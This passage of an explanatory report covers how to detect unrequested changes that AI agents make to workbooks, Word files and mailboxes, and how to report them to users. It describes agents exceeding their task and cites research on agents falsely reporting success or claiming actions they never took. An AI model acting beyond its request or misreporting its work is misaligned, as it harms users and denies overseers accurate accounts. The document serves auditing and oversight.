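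| Filtered row | The same mark, with the filter's conditions stored separately | Look for blue row numbers and a funnel icon in the header | Alter some totals as well |
| Collapsed group | The same mark, with an outline level | Look for a plus sign in the margin | Same as a hidden row |
| Number format that masks a value | The styles part | Select the cell and read the formula bar | Blank a cell that totals still count |
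| Named range | A list in the workbook part | Formulas > Name Manager | Redirect every formula that uses the name |
| Sheet protection | A setting in the sheet's part | See whether the Review tab offers "Unprotect Sheet" | Let people overwrite formulas, or stop them from entering data |
| Data validation | A list of rules in the sheet's part | Home > Find & Select > Data Validation | Let in entries that Excel used to reject |

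A user can hide or unhide a sheet from the menu on its tab. Only code can make a sheet "very hidden", according to Microsoft's *Retrieve a list of the hidden worksheets in a spreadsheet document*. The file format's reference text, in docx4java's *ST_SheetState (Sheet Visibility Types)*, states that users can't display such a sheet from Excel's interface. If an agent changes a sheet from hidden to very hidden, the tabs look the same, but the sheet disappears from the Unhide list. Microsoft's sample program lists both kinds of hidden sheet together, so comparing its output before and after the task would miss the change. A snapshot should instead store each sheet's exact visibility value.

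Hiding a sheet doesn't protect its contents, because anyone who can download the workbook can unhide it. That now includes 14 people at the auditor's firm. The manager's hidden sheet holds only the list of permitted statuses, so showing it does little harm. If it held salaries, the agent would have made them visible in one click to people who had no reason to search for them.

### Hidden rows, masked values and names

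Excel includes hidden rows in its calculations unless a formula excludes them. Suppose three rows contain 100, 200 and 300, and someone hides the middle one. SUM still returns 600. SUBTOTAL, a function for filtered lists, returns 600 with the option code 9 and 400 with the code 109. If a filter hides the row instead, SUBTOTAL returns 400 with either code. An agent can therefore change a total by hiding a row, without editing any value or formula. Charts also leave out hidden rows by default.

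For this reason, a comparison should record whether a person, a filter or a collapsed group hid each row. It also has to match rows between the two versions before comparing them, because the program in Microsoft's *Retrieve a list of the hidden rows or columns in a spreadsheet* returns hidden rows by number. If rows 40 to 45 are hidden and an agent inserts a row above them, comparing row numbers would wrongly suggest that it revealed row 40 and hid row 46.

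The Document Inspector's "Remove All" button deletes hidden rows, columns and sheets. Microsoft warns that this can change formula results and that Undo may not restore the content. If a hidden row or column belongs to a table header or a PivotTable (a summary table that Excel builds from other data), the Inspector unhides it instead. An agent that used this tool to tidy a workbook before sharing it could delete some hidden content and reveal the rest.

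Number formats can hide a value without hiding its cell. A format made of three semicolons displays nothing, whatever the cell contains, though totals still include the value. The formula bar shows the value when someone selects the cell, but people have little reason to select a cell that looks empty.

A named range gives a label such as "Costs" to a group of cells, so a formula can use the label instead of cell addresses. Suppose "Costs" covers rows 2 to 60 and the last ten rows are still empty. If an agent shortens the range to rows 2 to 50, totals that use the label stay correct until someone fills in row 51, which the formulas will leave out. Some names don't appear in the Name Manager, though the Document Inspector can detect them.

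Removing sheet protection lets people type over formulas by mistake, while adding it can lock out colleagues who need to enter data. Excel treats every cell on a protected sheet as locked unless someone has unlocked it. A program that edits the file directly can ignore the protection unless the file is encrypted.

### Data validation and the misspelt status

Data validation can limit a cell to a list of choices, a range of numbers or dates, or text of a certain length. Microsoft's *More on data validation* describes three responses to an invalid entry. "Stop" rejects it, "Warning" lets the user choose whether to keep it, and "Information" lets the user accept it by clicking OK. If an agent changes "Stop" to "Warning", the permitted entries stay the same, but users can now keep invalid ones. A comparison of validation settings should therefore include the response as well as the conditions.

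In the manager's workbook, a data validation rule limited the status column to "Approved", "Pending" and "Rejected". The column covers 60 budget lines worth $240,000, and a formula adds up the amounts for each status. The agent removed the rule without changing any of the 60 entries, so every cell and total stayed the same.

Three weeks later, a colleague approves an $8,000 line that was pending and types "Aproved". The old rule would have rejected the entry. Now Excel accepts it, and the line drops out of all three totals:

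| Status | Right after the task | If the colleague spells it correctly | With "Aproved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | $150,000 | $158,000 | $150,000 |
| Pending | $60,000 | $52,000 | $52,000 |
| Rejected | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Sum of the three | $240,000 | $240,000 | $232,000 |

The approved total looks plausible because it hasn't changed since the day before. A check row that subtracted the three totals from the full budget would show $8,000 instead of zero. Without one, the manager may find the mistake only when somebody asks why the line is missing. A space typed after "Approved" would have the same effect as the misspelling, and nobody could see it.

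Validation offers only partial protection because it checks what people type into a cell, but not what they copy or fill into it. Microsoft's *Display or hide circles around invalid data* adds that formulas and macros can also produce invalid entries. The rule wouldn't have stopped an agent from writing a wrong status directly into the file, so a comparison should check the agent's entries against the rules that applied before the task.

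Restoring the rule doesn't correct entries that people made while it was missing, and Excel doesn't warn about them. After restoring the rule, the manager should run the command "Circle Invalid Data", which draws a red circle around every cell that breaks its rule. The command can't find these entries while the rule is missing.

Excel stores each rule once, with a list of the cells it covers. Inserting or copying cells can split one rule into several without changing what any cell accepts. To avoid reporting such a split as a change, the program can look up which rule applies to each cell. If *r*(*c*) is the rule for cell *c* before the task and *r′*(*c*) is the rule afterwards, the affected cells are:

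{*c* : *r′*(*c*) ≠ *r*(*c*)}

For the status column, the result is 60 cells that had a rule and now have none.

A validation rule can also disappear without any command to remove it. In Heptapod's *Type of data validation being removed when saving excel file*, a user reports that saving a workbook with the openpyxl library removed drop-down lists whose choices were on another sheet but kept those whose choices were typed directly into the rule. Heptapod's *Openpyxl loses data validations referencing lists of cells for drop-downs* describes the same loss when the choices were on a hidden sheet named "Lists".

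In a third report, Heptapod's *Possibility for pass-through on non-standard data validation?*, the rules were on a sheet that the user's program hadn't tried to edit. The user thought Excel had stored them in an extension that openpyxl didn't support. These reports don't show whether the current version of openpyxl still loses such rules. But the manager's workbook is set up the same way, so an agent could have removed the validation just by saving the March figures.

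### What Excel's Show Changes pane records

A user who suspects that an agent changed too much can open Show Changes on Excel's Review tab. Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* explains that the pane lists edits from the past 365 days, newest first, and shows who made each edit, when and where they made it, and the previous value. The pane groups bulk edits into one entry that the user can expand.

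The pane covers cell values and formulas, including the effects of moving, sorting, inserting and deleting cells. According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, the changes it leaves out include:

- hiding cells or ranges, and filtering
- formatting
- edits to charts, shapes and other objects
- PivotTable operations

Microsoft says this list covers only some of the omissions. Validation rules, sheet protection and named ranges aren't on it, but they aren't cell values or formulas either, so the pane may not show changes to them. In the manager's case, the pane would list the new March figures but probably neither of the unrequested changes. Three weeks later, it would list "Aproved" as an ordinary edit by the colleague, without showing that the agent had made the mistake possible.

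The pane can also lose the edits it normally records. Excel may clear it when someone:

- edits the workbook in an older or one-time-purchase version of Excel
- uses a feature that co-authoring doesn't fully support or that Show Changes doesn't track
- uploads the file, saves a copy or replaces the file

The last of these is a common way for a program to work. An agent that downloads the workbook, edits the copy and uploads it over the original may leave the manager with an empty pane. If an agent works through an add-in or other code instead, the pane may list its edits without the previous values. Anyone using the workbook in Excel for the web can also clear the list for everybody with a reset option in the File menu, and this can't be undone.

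Version history survives a reset and can also show older changes. The manager could open the version from before the task and notice that it has one fewer tab. But to discover the missing validation this way, the manager would have to think to check for it in both versions.

### What Google Sheets records

Google Sheets has two histories, one for the whole file and one for each cell. The cell history shows who last edited the cell directly, when, and the values before and after. When Google (2019) announced the feature, it listed the edits shown as adding, changing or removing content or a link, and changing a formula. According to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, the cell history may leave out added or deleted rows and columns, format changes, and changes made by formulas.

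The file's version history covers more, but its default display leaves out much of the spreadsheet. According to Google's *Understand changes more quickly with condensed version history in Sheets* (2025), it now shows only rows in which a cell changed, so a sheet with no changes has all its rows hidden. Some images may not appear either. The user has to select "Show unmodified rows" to see everything.

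Showing only the rows with changed cells makes edited figures easier to find but hidden changes harder to notice. If removing a validation rule doesn't count as a change to a cell, the affected rows don't appear. Google describes the display as highlighting changed cells, so even when all rows are showing, it may not mark every changed setting.

Google doesn't give a retention period like Excel's 365 days. It may merge versions, which makes it harder to separate an agent's work from the edits around it. The owner can permanently delete unnamed versions, and only people who can edit the file can see its version history. A user can reduce these problems by naming the current version before the agent starts, because Google doesn't merge named versions and the commands for deleting history don't remove them. Each spreadsheet can have up to 15 named versions.

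### Correct edits in changed workbooks

Real agents have made changes much like those in the manager's workbook. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, introduced OfficeEditBench, a benchmark of 170 tasks in which an agent edits existing Excel, PowerPoint and Word files. They tested three products, WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, and froze the results on September 26, 2026.

Each task has a contract that lists the required changes and the protected state, meaning everything checked that should not change. In one task, an analyst asks the agent to correct California's electricity total for January 2024 from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The agent has to update the workbook, a chart in the presentation and the related conclusions, while leaving the source records and the figures for other states and months unchanged.

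If *W* is the set of files before the task and *W′* the set afterwards, the contract requires:

- *t*(*W′*) = 1 for every required change *t*
- *q*(*W′*) ≡ *q*(*W*) for every protected item *q*

The sign ≡ stands for whatever comparison the researchers wrote for that task, so the files don't have to be identical byte for byte. An output passes only if it meets every condition, including any requirement to ask the user a question first.

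| Level | What the tasks involve | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A small edit to one file | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium | Business edits, some across linked files | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard | Changes across a workbook, a presentation and a document | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Codex made the requested edit in all 50 Easy tasks. Its eight failures were all on Excel workbooks, and each happened because a hidden sheet named "Lists" was visible in the file Codex returned. Wu and Wu compared the input and output files and found no other difference in the structure they checked, including sheet order, merged cells, tables, and hidden rows and columns.

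This happened in eight of the 20 Easy spreadsheet tasks. It was avoidable, since WorkBuddy and Doubao met the full contract on the same eight tasks, though WorkBuddy needed retries to deliver two of the files. Wu and Wu don't explain why the sheet became visible, and they point out that the change alone doesn't make a workbook unusable.

An average score would have made the problem hard to see. Each of the eight workbooks scored 90 out of 100, because the edit was worth 70 points and the sheet structure only 10. Codex averaged 98.4 on the Easy tasks and WorkBuddy 91.6, although WorkBuddy passed one more task.

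A change in a Medium task was even harder to notice. WorkBuddy returned a workbook with the right numbers and a correct chart, but the workbook failed checks that its formulas were still editable and still responded to the source data. The person who ran WorkBuddy for the test reported that it had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant. The logs record the failed checks but not their cause.

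If the source values are 10, 20 and 30, a cell with a formula for their average and a cell with the typed number both show 20. When someone corrects the 30 to 60, the formula gives 30 but the typed number stays at 20. Comparing the formulas in the two snapshots reveals right after the task that a typed number has replaced a formula. An office can also test an important total by changing one input in a copy of the workbook and checking that the total changes.

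The Medium results suggest how often a correct edit comes with another problem. WorkBuddy's outputs passed all the checks on required changes in 45 tasks, but eight of those outputs still failed the contract. Codex's outputs passed the same kind of checks in 49 tasks, and five of them failed the contract.

### How far to trust the automatic checks

An agent can fail a check in OfficeEditBench without damaging anything. In one task, Codex put the exact January figure, 20.075477 million megawatt-hours, in a chart. The checking program rejected it because the reference answer was rounded to 20.0755 million, which is 23 megawatt-hours too high. In another task, Codex wrote in its notes that the rate excluded cancelled flights, but the program required a particular Chinese phrase.

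Some failures may have no visible effect. The person who ran WorkBuddy attributed five failed Word tasks to renumbered style identifiers, the internal codes that connect text to its formatting. The stored results don't include these identifiers, so Wu and Wu kept the verdicts but treated the explanation as unconfirmed.

The zeros on the Hard tasks also need careful interpretation, because each file that Codex and Doubao delivered had to pass between 34 and 63 checks, and one failure was enough to reject the whole output. No delivered output passed all the checks on required changes, so strictness about protected state wasn't the only reason for the zeros.

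Nobody has compared the program's verdicts with independent human judgments. The program rejected every Easy test file in which the researchers had planted an unrelated change, but that doesn't show how often it rejects acceptable work. The products also didn't run under matched conditions. Some results include retries, and the records don't show that every agent was kept from seeing the reference answers. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking the three products. The eight "Lists" sheets are stronger evidence, because Wu and Wu inspected the files themselves.

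### When hidden rows reappear

Revealing content can do more harm than hiding it, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb learned in September 2008. Its client Barclays was buying parts of the bankrupt investment bank Lehman Brothers, and the firm had to give the bankruptcy court a list of the Lehman contracts included in the deal.

Barclays sent the list of contracts as an Excel workbook at 7:48 p.m. on September 18, according to the law firm's court motion, as reported by IT World Canada. The workbook had almost 1,000 rows and more than 24,000 cells, and the firm had to turn it into a PDF for the court's website before midnight. Some rows were hidden because they listed contracts Barclays didn't want, which were also marked "N" for "No".

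A first-year associate who didn't know the workbook had hidden rows resized all its rows. This made the hidden rows visible, but without their "N" marks, according to Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets*. The PDF the firm sent at 11:37 p.m. included 179 contracts that it shouldn't have.

The sale closed on September 22 with the wrong list, and the error was not discovered until October 1, according to Above the Law's *The Case For Sleep*, which drew on the motion and the associates' sworn statements. Barclays then posted a corrected list and asked the court to exclude the 179 contracts.

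The associate had changed only the formatting. In Excel, a hidden row is in effect a row with no height, so giving every row the same height reveals the hidden ones. Today's Show Changes pane wouldn't list the edit, because it omits formatting and hiding. Comparing the visible rows before and after the edit would have revealed 179 contracts that were hidden when the workbook arrived. The PDF didn't show which rows had been hidden, so the court and the other parties couldn't have found the error by inspecting it.

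An agent asked to "make this table readable" or "export this as a PDF" could easily do the same. The risk is greatest when people record a decision about a row by hiding it. If the "N" had stayed visible next to each contract, a reader could have questioned the list.

### When a sheet should stay hidden

Some professional standards treat hidden content as a fault. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, in which agents build 101 financial workbooks that are graded on 129 criteria. One criterion bars hidden rows and columns unless they are collapsed inside a group, where a plus sign shows the reader they exist. Another bars hidden and "very hidden" sheets, but allows a legitimate one if the workbook discloses and justifies it. A third bars white text on a white background and number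 formats that make a filled cell look blank.

These rules make sense for a new financial model, because a reviewer can't check hidden calculations. MBABench-2.0 also requires data validation on important input cells where the task calls for it, and a drop-down list usually relies on a hidden sheet. Microsoft suggests putting the choices on a separate sheet, hiding that sheet, and protecting the workbook so users can't access the list. The hidden sheet in the manager's workbook serves the same purpose.

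An agent that applied the rules for new workbooks to an existing one might unhide such a sheet to make the file more transparent. This would violate OfficeEditBench's contract because the user asked for something else. A colleague might then delete the unfamiliar tab or add a fourth status to it, which would break or change any drop-down list that still depended on the sheet.

If a sheet was hidden before the task, an agent updating the March figures should leave it hidden. If the agent thinks the sheet is a problem, it can tell the manager and let the manager decide.

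## Properties, comments and other unseen parts of text documents

In the covering memo, the agent deleted a reviewer's comment but didn't change the text. The parts of a text document that readers don't normally see often record how the text was developed, including who objected to a sentence or approved it. Neither of Word's two tools for tracing edits, Track Changes and Compare, covers all of these parts.

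### What Track Changes and Compare report

While Track Changes is on, Word underlines additions, strikes through deletions and shows each person's edits in a different colour, according to Microsoft's *Track changes in Word*. Word's Compare feature takes two versions of a document and produces a third that shows the differences as tracked changes, according to Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option*. It can therefore find untracked edits, as long as the user still has the earlier version.

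The table below also draws on Microsoft's list of edits that Word can mark and its programmers' reference for Compare, *_Application.CompareDocuments Method*. "Not listed" means that kind of change does not appear in the documentation.

| Part | What it holds | Track Changes | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body text and its formatting | What people read | Yes | Yes |
| Headers and footers | Often a version number, an effective date or the word "Confidential" | Yes | Yes |
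| Hidden text | Text with the font setting "hidden" | Hiding it counts as formatting | Hiding it counts as formatting |
| Comments | Remarks, replies and whether someone has resolved them | No | Yes |
| Tracked-change history | Who proposed each edit, when, and the old wording | No, accepting an edit removes its mark | No |
| Document properties | Author, title, creation date, who last saved the file | Not listed | Not listed |
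| Document settings | Whether Track Changes is on, and limits on editing | Not listed | Not listed |
| Custom XML data | Values that can fill in fields in the text | Not listed | Not listed |

In the list of tracked edits, "Property changed" refers to the formatting of text, not to document properties such as the author.

Track Changes can miss ordinary text edits too. If an agent turns it off, rewrites a clause and turns it back on, the older marks remain but the new clause has none, and a reader may assume the marks are complete. The "Just Mine" setting tracks only the current user's edits, so edits an agent makes through its own account could go unmarked. Word can also be set not to track formatting or moved text in a particular document, as an answer on Microsoft's support forum explains. A program that writes directly to the file bypasses Track Changes unless it adds the marks itself.

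Losing a setting or custom data can cause trouble later. Suppose a contract template fills in the client's name in six places from one stored value, and an agent cleans the file with the Document Inspector. According to Microsoft, Word then removes such links and converts the last value to ordinary text. The page looks the same, but when someone corrects the name in one place, the other five will not change.

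### Labels, retention and Google Docs

Some information about a document depends on the online service as well as the file. In Microsoft 365, a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" can restrict who opens a document, and a retention label can set how long the service keeps it or when it gets deleted. An agent that copies the text into a new file may not copy either label. The new document has the same text, but more people may be able to open it, and the service may delete it too early. Neither Track Changes nor Compare is designed to show label changes, so a snapshot program has to read the labels separately.

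Google Docs has similar features. Suggestions correspond to tracked changes, and resolved comments leave the margin but stay in the comment history. Organisations can add classification labels to files in Drive, and administrators can set retention rules in Google Vault. Google Docs can also compare two documents and show the differences as suggestions. Version history stays with the original document, so if an agent exports a document, edits the copy and imports it as a new document, the new one lacks the earlier history.

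### A comment deleted or resolved

A resolved comment in Word disappears from the margin but stays in the Comments pane, where people can reopen it. Deleting the thread removes it permanently, according to Microsoft's *Resolve comments in Word for the web*. In the default view, the page looks the same whether the thread was resolved or deleted.

Wrongly resolving a comment can mislead people more than deleting it, though a deleted comment is harder to get back. If a reviewer asks whether a figure is right and an agent resolves the comment after rewording the sentence, colleagues may think that somebody checked the figure. A snapshot should therefore record whether each comment is resolved as well as its text. Word stores these in separate parts of the file, so a program that reads only the comments' text would miss the change.

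The program should also compare the wording of each comment. Microsoft's *Using Modern comments in Word* states that users can't edit other people's comments in the usual view but can in the Reviewing pane. Changed wording could therefore appear under the name of a reviewer who didn't write it.

The reviewer may not be notified of any of this. Microsoft's *Modern Comments in Word* describes emails to people mentioned in a new comment and to the person who started the thread, but it describes none for deletions. Some users can also assign a task to a colleague in a comment, and deleting the thread may remove the only written record of that task.

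### An accepted tracked change

Suppose a supplier's lawyer uses Track Changes to change a payment term from 30 days to 60, and the office hasn't yet agreed. An agent asked to tidy the contract accepts all changes. The contract now gives 60 days as ordinary text, without the old figure or the lawyer's name, and nothing on the page shows that the term was still under negotiation.

The "No Markup" setting displays a document as if all tracked changes had been accepted, but leaves the marks in the file. Accepting the changes removes the marks, and someone reading with this setting sees the same page before and after.

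Word's Compare feature doesn't help detect that an agent has accepted all the tracked changes in a document. If either version contains tracked changes, Word offers to accept them before comparing the documents. If the agent did nothing else, accepting the changes in the earlier version produces the agent's version, so Compare finds no difference in the text.

A snapshot program can detect the change by reading the marks. Suppose the earlier file contains one pending deletion ("30") and one insertion ("60"), and the later file contains no marks. The agent accepted the edit if the later text is "60" and rejected it if the text is "30". The earlier snapshot also contains the lawyer's name and the date.

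### An author or date overwritten

Word stores names and dates in the document properties and on each comment and tracked change. An agent asked to remove personal information before sharing a file might delete all these names and dates. According to Legal Office Guru's *Why does Track Changes show “Author” for all changes?*, removing all personal information with the Document Inspector also turns on a setting that deletes it again at every save. Tracked changes then show "Author" instead of a name. Turning the setting off restores names for future edits, but users can't recover the names on changes already saved. Some versions of Word now warn users when this setting is on.

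Like a mail rule, this setting keeps acting after the agent has finished. The agent may have removed the names from one finished draft, but the setting also removes the names of colleagues who keep working on that file. A change report should list the setting separately from the missing names, because the user can still turn the setting off.

The names in a Word comparison document aren't reliable evidence of who made an edit, because a program that runs Compare can supply the name that Word attaches to the differences. Another version of the command has an option, off by default, that removes user information from the result.

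A document's dates can change when an agent creates a new file instead of editing the old one. A document made with the python-docx library, for example, starts from a template that lists "python-docx" as the author and has a creation date in 2013. Unless the program replaces these values, a new memo will appear to be more than ten years old.

### Rebuilding a file from its text

An agent can delete comments and accept tracked changes without any command to do either. This happens when it extracts the text from a Word file, edits it and writes the result to a new file, which lacks anything the extraction left out.

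According to Pandoc's *Reader options*, the converter pandoc by default accepts all insertions and deletions in a Word file and ignores comments. An agent that converts a contract to plain text this way, corrects one typing error and converts it back has also accepted the payment term a lawyer proposed as a tracked change and deleted every comment. The setting "all" keeps the tracked changes and comments, but the agent has to choose it.

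Word opens the new file without a warning even if its comments, headers, footnotes or settings are missing. According to Microsoft's *Structure of a WordprocessingML Document*, a valid file needs only the main document part.

A program that reads only the body of a Word file can miss tracked changes as well as everything in the other parts of the archive, according to *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026). Word stores tracked changes in the body but nests them one level deeper than ordinary text, so a program that reads only the ordinary level skips both the old wording and the new. For the lawyer's edit, it would return "payment within days", and an agent that rebuilt the contract from this would have neither number.

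The researchers' own program had the same problem, which they discovered when they ran Microsoft's Office Comprehension Benchmark, a set of questions about real Office files. Of the 326 questions about Word documents, their program scored zero on those about headers, footers, footnotes and properties. Adding the missing parts raised its overall score from 0.853 to 0.959 out of 1. The four other converters they tested, including plain text extraction, all scored zero on the 14 questions about document properties and the eight about footnotes, and 0.091 on the 11 about comments.

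In their main experiment, they asked models to list the requirements that authors had marked in red or highlighted in 76 policy documents. With the researchers' program, which keeps colours, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.690 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of marked requirements a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. It scored 0.075 with plain text and 0.150 with the converter docling. With docling, it wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, compared with 1.1% with the researchers' program. The model could not tell that docling had dropped the colours, and it often guessed.

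These tests involved answering questions about documents, not editing them. They show what an agent may not know about when it rebuilds a file, but not how often agents rebuild files or what is missing from the rebuilt files.

### Unpacking and repacking a file

An agent can avoid rebuilding the document by opening the archive, editing the XML inside and packing it up again. This can preserve every part, but it can also break the connections between them. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports both this method and its failures in an examination of unsuccessful runs. The XML uses short prefixes to show which vocabulary a label belongs to. Some libraries rename these prefixes when they save a part, while other places in the file still use the old names. Word may then refuse to open the file or silently discard the agent's edits. The paper gives this as an example and doesn't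 count how often it happened.

The benchmark has 280 formatting tasks based on real Word documents. For each task, the researchers reset the formatting of one object, such as a table or a header, and asked the agent to restore it. They wrote three versions of every request: one listing each change, one pointing to another object to copy, and one leaving the agent to work out the right formatting from the document. Each of six agent systems attempted all 840 versions once, with access to Word's programming interface.

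The researchers separately checked whether the rest of the document was unchanged:

| Agent | Requested formatting fully correct | No change found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 60.2% | 90.6% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 41.5% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code (GLM 5.2) | 36.0% | 90.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 32.3% | 55.7% |
| Kimi CLI (Kimi K2.6) | 31.5% | 85.1% |

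How well an agent made the requested edit did not reliably predict whether it left the rest of the document unchanged. Codex with GPT-5.5 restored the formatting more often than Claude Code with GLM 5.2, but it was nearly four times as likely to fail the check on the rest of the document. Common problems included changing text and spreading formatting to unrelated objects.

The second column could understate or overstate how many documents stayed intact. It covers all 840 runs, so it may count runs that produced no usable file as failures. But the benchmark's 13 object types don't include comments or document properties, so an agent could have deleted every comment and still passed. The results also don't show how the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would do.

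In another experiment in the paper, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of the pages that differed between two versions of a document, along with a list of 81 formatting attributes, and asked which attributes had changed. About 74% of its answers were right, but it found only 35% of the changes. It often missed differences in font and line spacing. A change report that relied on a model comparing pictures of pages would miss many formatting changes, as well as everything that doesn't appear on the page.

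Neither paper measured how often users notice such losses. Nine people did the WordInferBench tasks for comparison, but nobody asked them to find an agent's unrequested changes.

### Which differences matter

Most differences between two versions of a Word file are routine, such as a new last-modified time or a new name for the last person to save the file. Word also updates some fields automatically, such as page numbers and today's date. Wyatt notes in *Stopping Automatic Changes from Being Tracked* that these updates can clutter tracked changes. A change report should omit such differences or group them in one line that the user can expand.

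Other metadata deserves a place in the report because people rely on it to make decisions:

- **Who approved a text.** This may be recorded only in a comment, a tracked change or a property that the organisation has added.
- **Which version is in force.** Headers often contain the version number and effective date. One section of a Word document can have separate headers for its first page, even pages and other pages, so checking one page isn't enough.
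- **What is confidential.** The marking may be in a header, a watermark or a sensitivity label, and an agent can remove one while leaving the others.

Zhao, Pandey and Misra found tracked changes in only 40 of 6,462 public policy documents, about 0.6%, but those documents were mostly finished, published texts. Drafts that colleagues are still reviewing probably contain far more tracked changes, and agents are likely to work on drafts.

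A change to the same property can be routine in one case and important in another. A later last-modified time is expected after an edit, but an earlier one suggests that an older copy replaced the file. Editing a document shouldn't change its creation date, so a new one suggests that the agent rebuilt the file, and the program should then look for missing comments, headers and settings. A new date in a date field is routine unless the agent replaced the field with typed text, which won't update.

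### The reviewer's comment in the covering memo

The manager's memo contains the sentence "Pending items total $60,000." The reviewer had attached the comment "Please check the $8,000 line before this goes to the auditor" to that sentence. The agent deleted the comment before anyone had resolved it, so the manager could now send the memo without knowing that anyone had a question about the figures.

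Track Changes wouldn't have recorded the deletion. Compare could reveal it if the manager opened the earlier version from the file's history and left comments selected in the options, but the manager has no reason to try this with a memo that looks unchanged. The snapshots show the comment's text, author, date and unresolved status, and the sentence it was attached to. The memo's new last-modified time adds nothing useful.

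The snapshots can also suggest how the comment disappeared. If the reviewer's other comments are still there, the agent probably deleted this one with a specific command. If all the comments are gone and the creation date is new, the agent probably rebuilt the file, and other parts may be missing too.

The request didn't mention the memo, so the manager can restore the earlier version without losing any work the agent was supposed to do. If a colleague has edited the memo since, restoring it would undo those edits, so the manager can instead add the comment again by hand. Word will show the manager's name and the current date on the new comment, so its text should include the reviewer's name and the original date.

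## Writing a report that shows the hidden changes

In the office manager's case, comparing the two snapshots produces 342 differences. Of these, 63 were plainly requested: 24 new March figures, one recalculated total and 38 newsletters moved to the trash. The other 279 are 213 new permission entries, 60 cells that lost their validation rule, three mail rules, an unhidden sheet, a missing comment and a missing attachment. A change report has to condense these differences into a page that the manager will read and can act on.

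The agent's own account is a poor basis for a change report. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) tested 16 models on tasks in simulated everyday apps. Agents reported success on unfinished work, or claimed actions they never took, in 27.4% of runs. The share rose to 61.4% when the researchers added four hazards, including a tool error that didn't show whether a change had gone through. A language model can help phrase the report, but the names and numbers should come from the recorded differences.

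Research on shared documents offers a starting point for the report's layout. Tam and Greenberg (2006), in *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, argue that people returning to shared work first need to know whether anything has changed, and may then want to know where, who, what, how, when and why. The framework separates the outcome (the difference between the start and the end) from the steps in between. The manager mainly needs the outcome, and the action log can supply the steps to anyone who wants them.

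### The finished report

The manager's report could look like this, with buttons in italics:

> **The task is done. The agent also made six changes you didn't ask for. Please look at the first three today.**
>
> You asked the agent to update the March figures in the budget workbook, share the workbook with the auditor and clear newsletters from your inbox.
>
> **Not requested**
>
> 1. **People at the auditor's firm can open all 212 files in the Budget folder.** You asked to share one file with one person. The agent shared the folder with a group, and we couldn't check how many people are in it. *Share only the workbook, only with the auditor.* This can't take back anything people have already read or downloaded.
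> 2. **Future invoices from Northgate Supplies will go to the trash.** The agent created three mail rules. In the past 90 days they would have trashed 96 of your 1,200 messages, including seven Northgate invoices. All seven contain the word "unsubscribe". *Delete the "unsubscribe" rule. Delete all three rules.* The rules haven't trashed any mail yet.
> 3. **A reviewer's question is missing from the covering memo.** It reads: "Please check the $8,000 line before this goes to the auditor." Nobody had marked it as resolved. *Restore the earlier memo.* Nobody has edited the memo since, so you won't lose other work.
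> 4. **The status column in the budget workbook now accepts misspelt entries.** A line with a misspelt status drops out of the totals. The 60 current entries are fine. *Restore the list of allowed statuses.* This won't correct mistakes people type before then.
> 5. **The file signed-lease.pdf is missing from a message your landlord sent last year.** We have no copy, so we can't restore it. *Ask the sender for a copy.*
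> 6. **The "Lists" tab in the budget workbook is now visible.** It contains only the allowed statuses. *Hide the tab.*
>
> **Requested**
>
> - The agent updated 24 March figures. Spending so far this year is now $58,900 instead of $39,400.
> - The auditor can open the budget workbook.
> - The agent moved 38 newsletters to the trash. You can recover them for 30 days.
>
> **Checked, no change:** mail forwarding, automatic replies, blocked senders, public links, hidden rows and columns, sheet protection.
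>
> **Not checked**
>
> - Who belongs to the auditor's group. The auditor can tell you.
> - Whether anyone has opened the 212 files. Your administrator may be able to find out.
> - Who else can read your mailbox. Your administrator can check.
>
> We compared your files and mailbox at 9:02 and 9:20 a.m. *See all 342 differences.*

### Deciding what the manager asked for

The program first has to turn the request into limits so that it can separate requested changes from unrequested ones. The tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* specify which item the agent may edit, which fields may change, whether it may notify anyone and whether related items are included. For example, permission to move one meeting in a series doesn't cover cancelling the series. The manager's request covers the March cells, the auditor's access to the workbook and the newsletters already in the inbox. Any other change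 counts as unrequested unless it follows directly from a requested one, as the new spending total does.

A single action can make both requested and unrequested changes. Sharing the folder gave the auditor the workbook, as requested, but also gave the whole group access to every file. The report therefore lists the auditor's access to the workbook under "Requested" and the rest in line 1. If it labelled the whole action as requested, the manager could miss the mistake.

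Some requests are ambiguous. "Clear newsletters from my inbox" could also mean keeping future newsletters out, and the volunteers who checked SABench's verdicts often disagreed about such cases. The program should list doubtful changes as unrequested, because the manager can read an unnecessary line in a few seconds but may not read a mail rule filed under "Requested". Repeating the request at the top of the report lets the manager judge the classification.

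Another option is to ask users for limits in advance. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built an interface called TaskVM that shows side by side the values the user wants, the facts that must stay the same and what the applications currently display. This works for things the user already worries about, such as a flight that must stay booked when a meeting moves. The manager probably wouldn't have thought to protect the data validation in a status column, so the default still has to cover whatever the user doesn't mention.

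### Grouping changes with one cause

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) let eight people try an early version of a spreadsheet agent that highlighted every cell it affected. Participants found this overwhelming when one step changed many cells, and preferred to see how the agent had calculated the results. The next version, Pista, combined the small operations behind each change or decision into one step.

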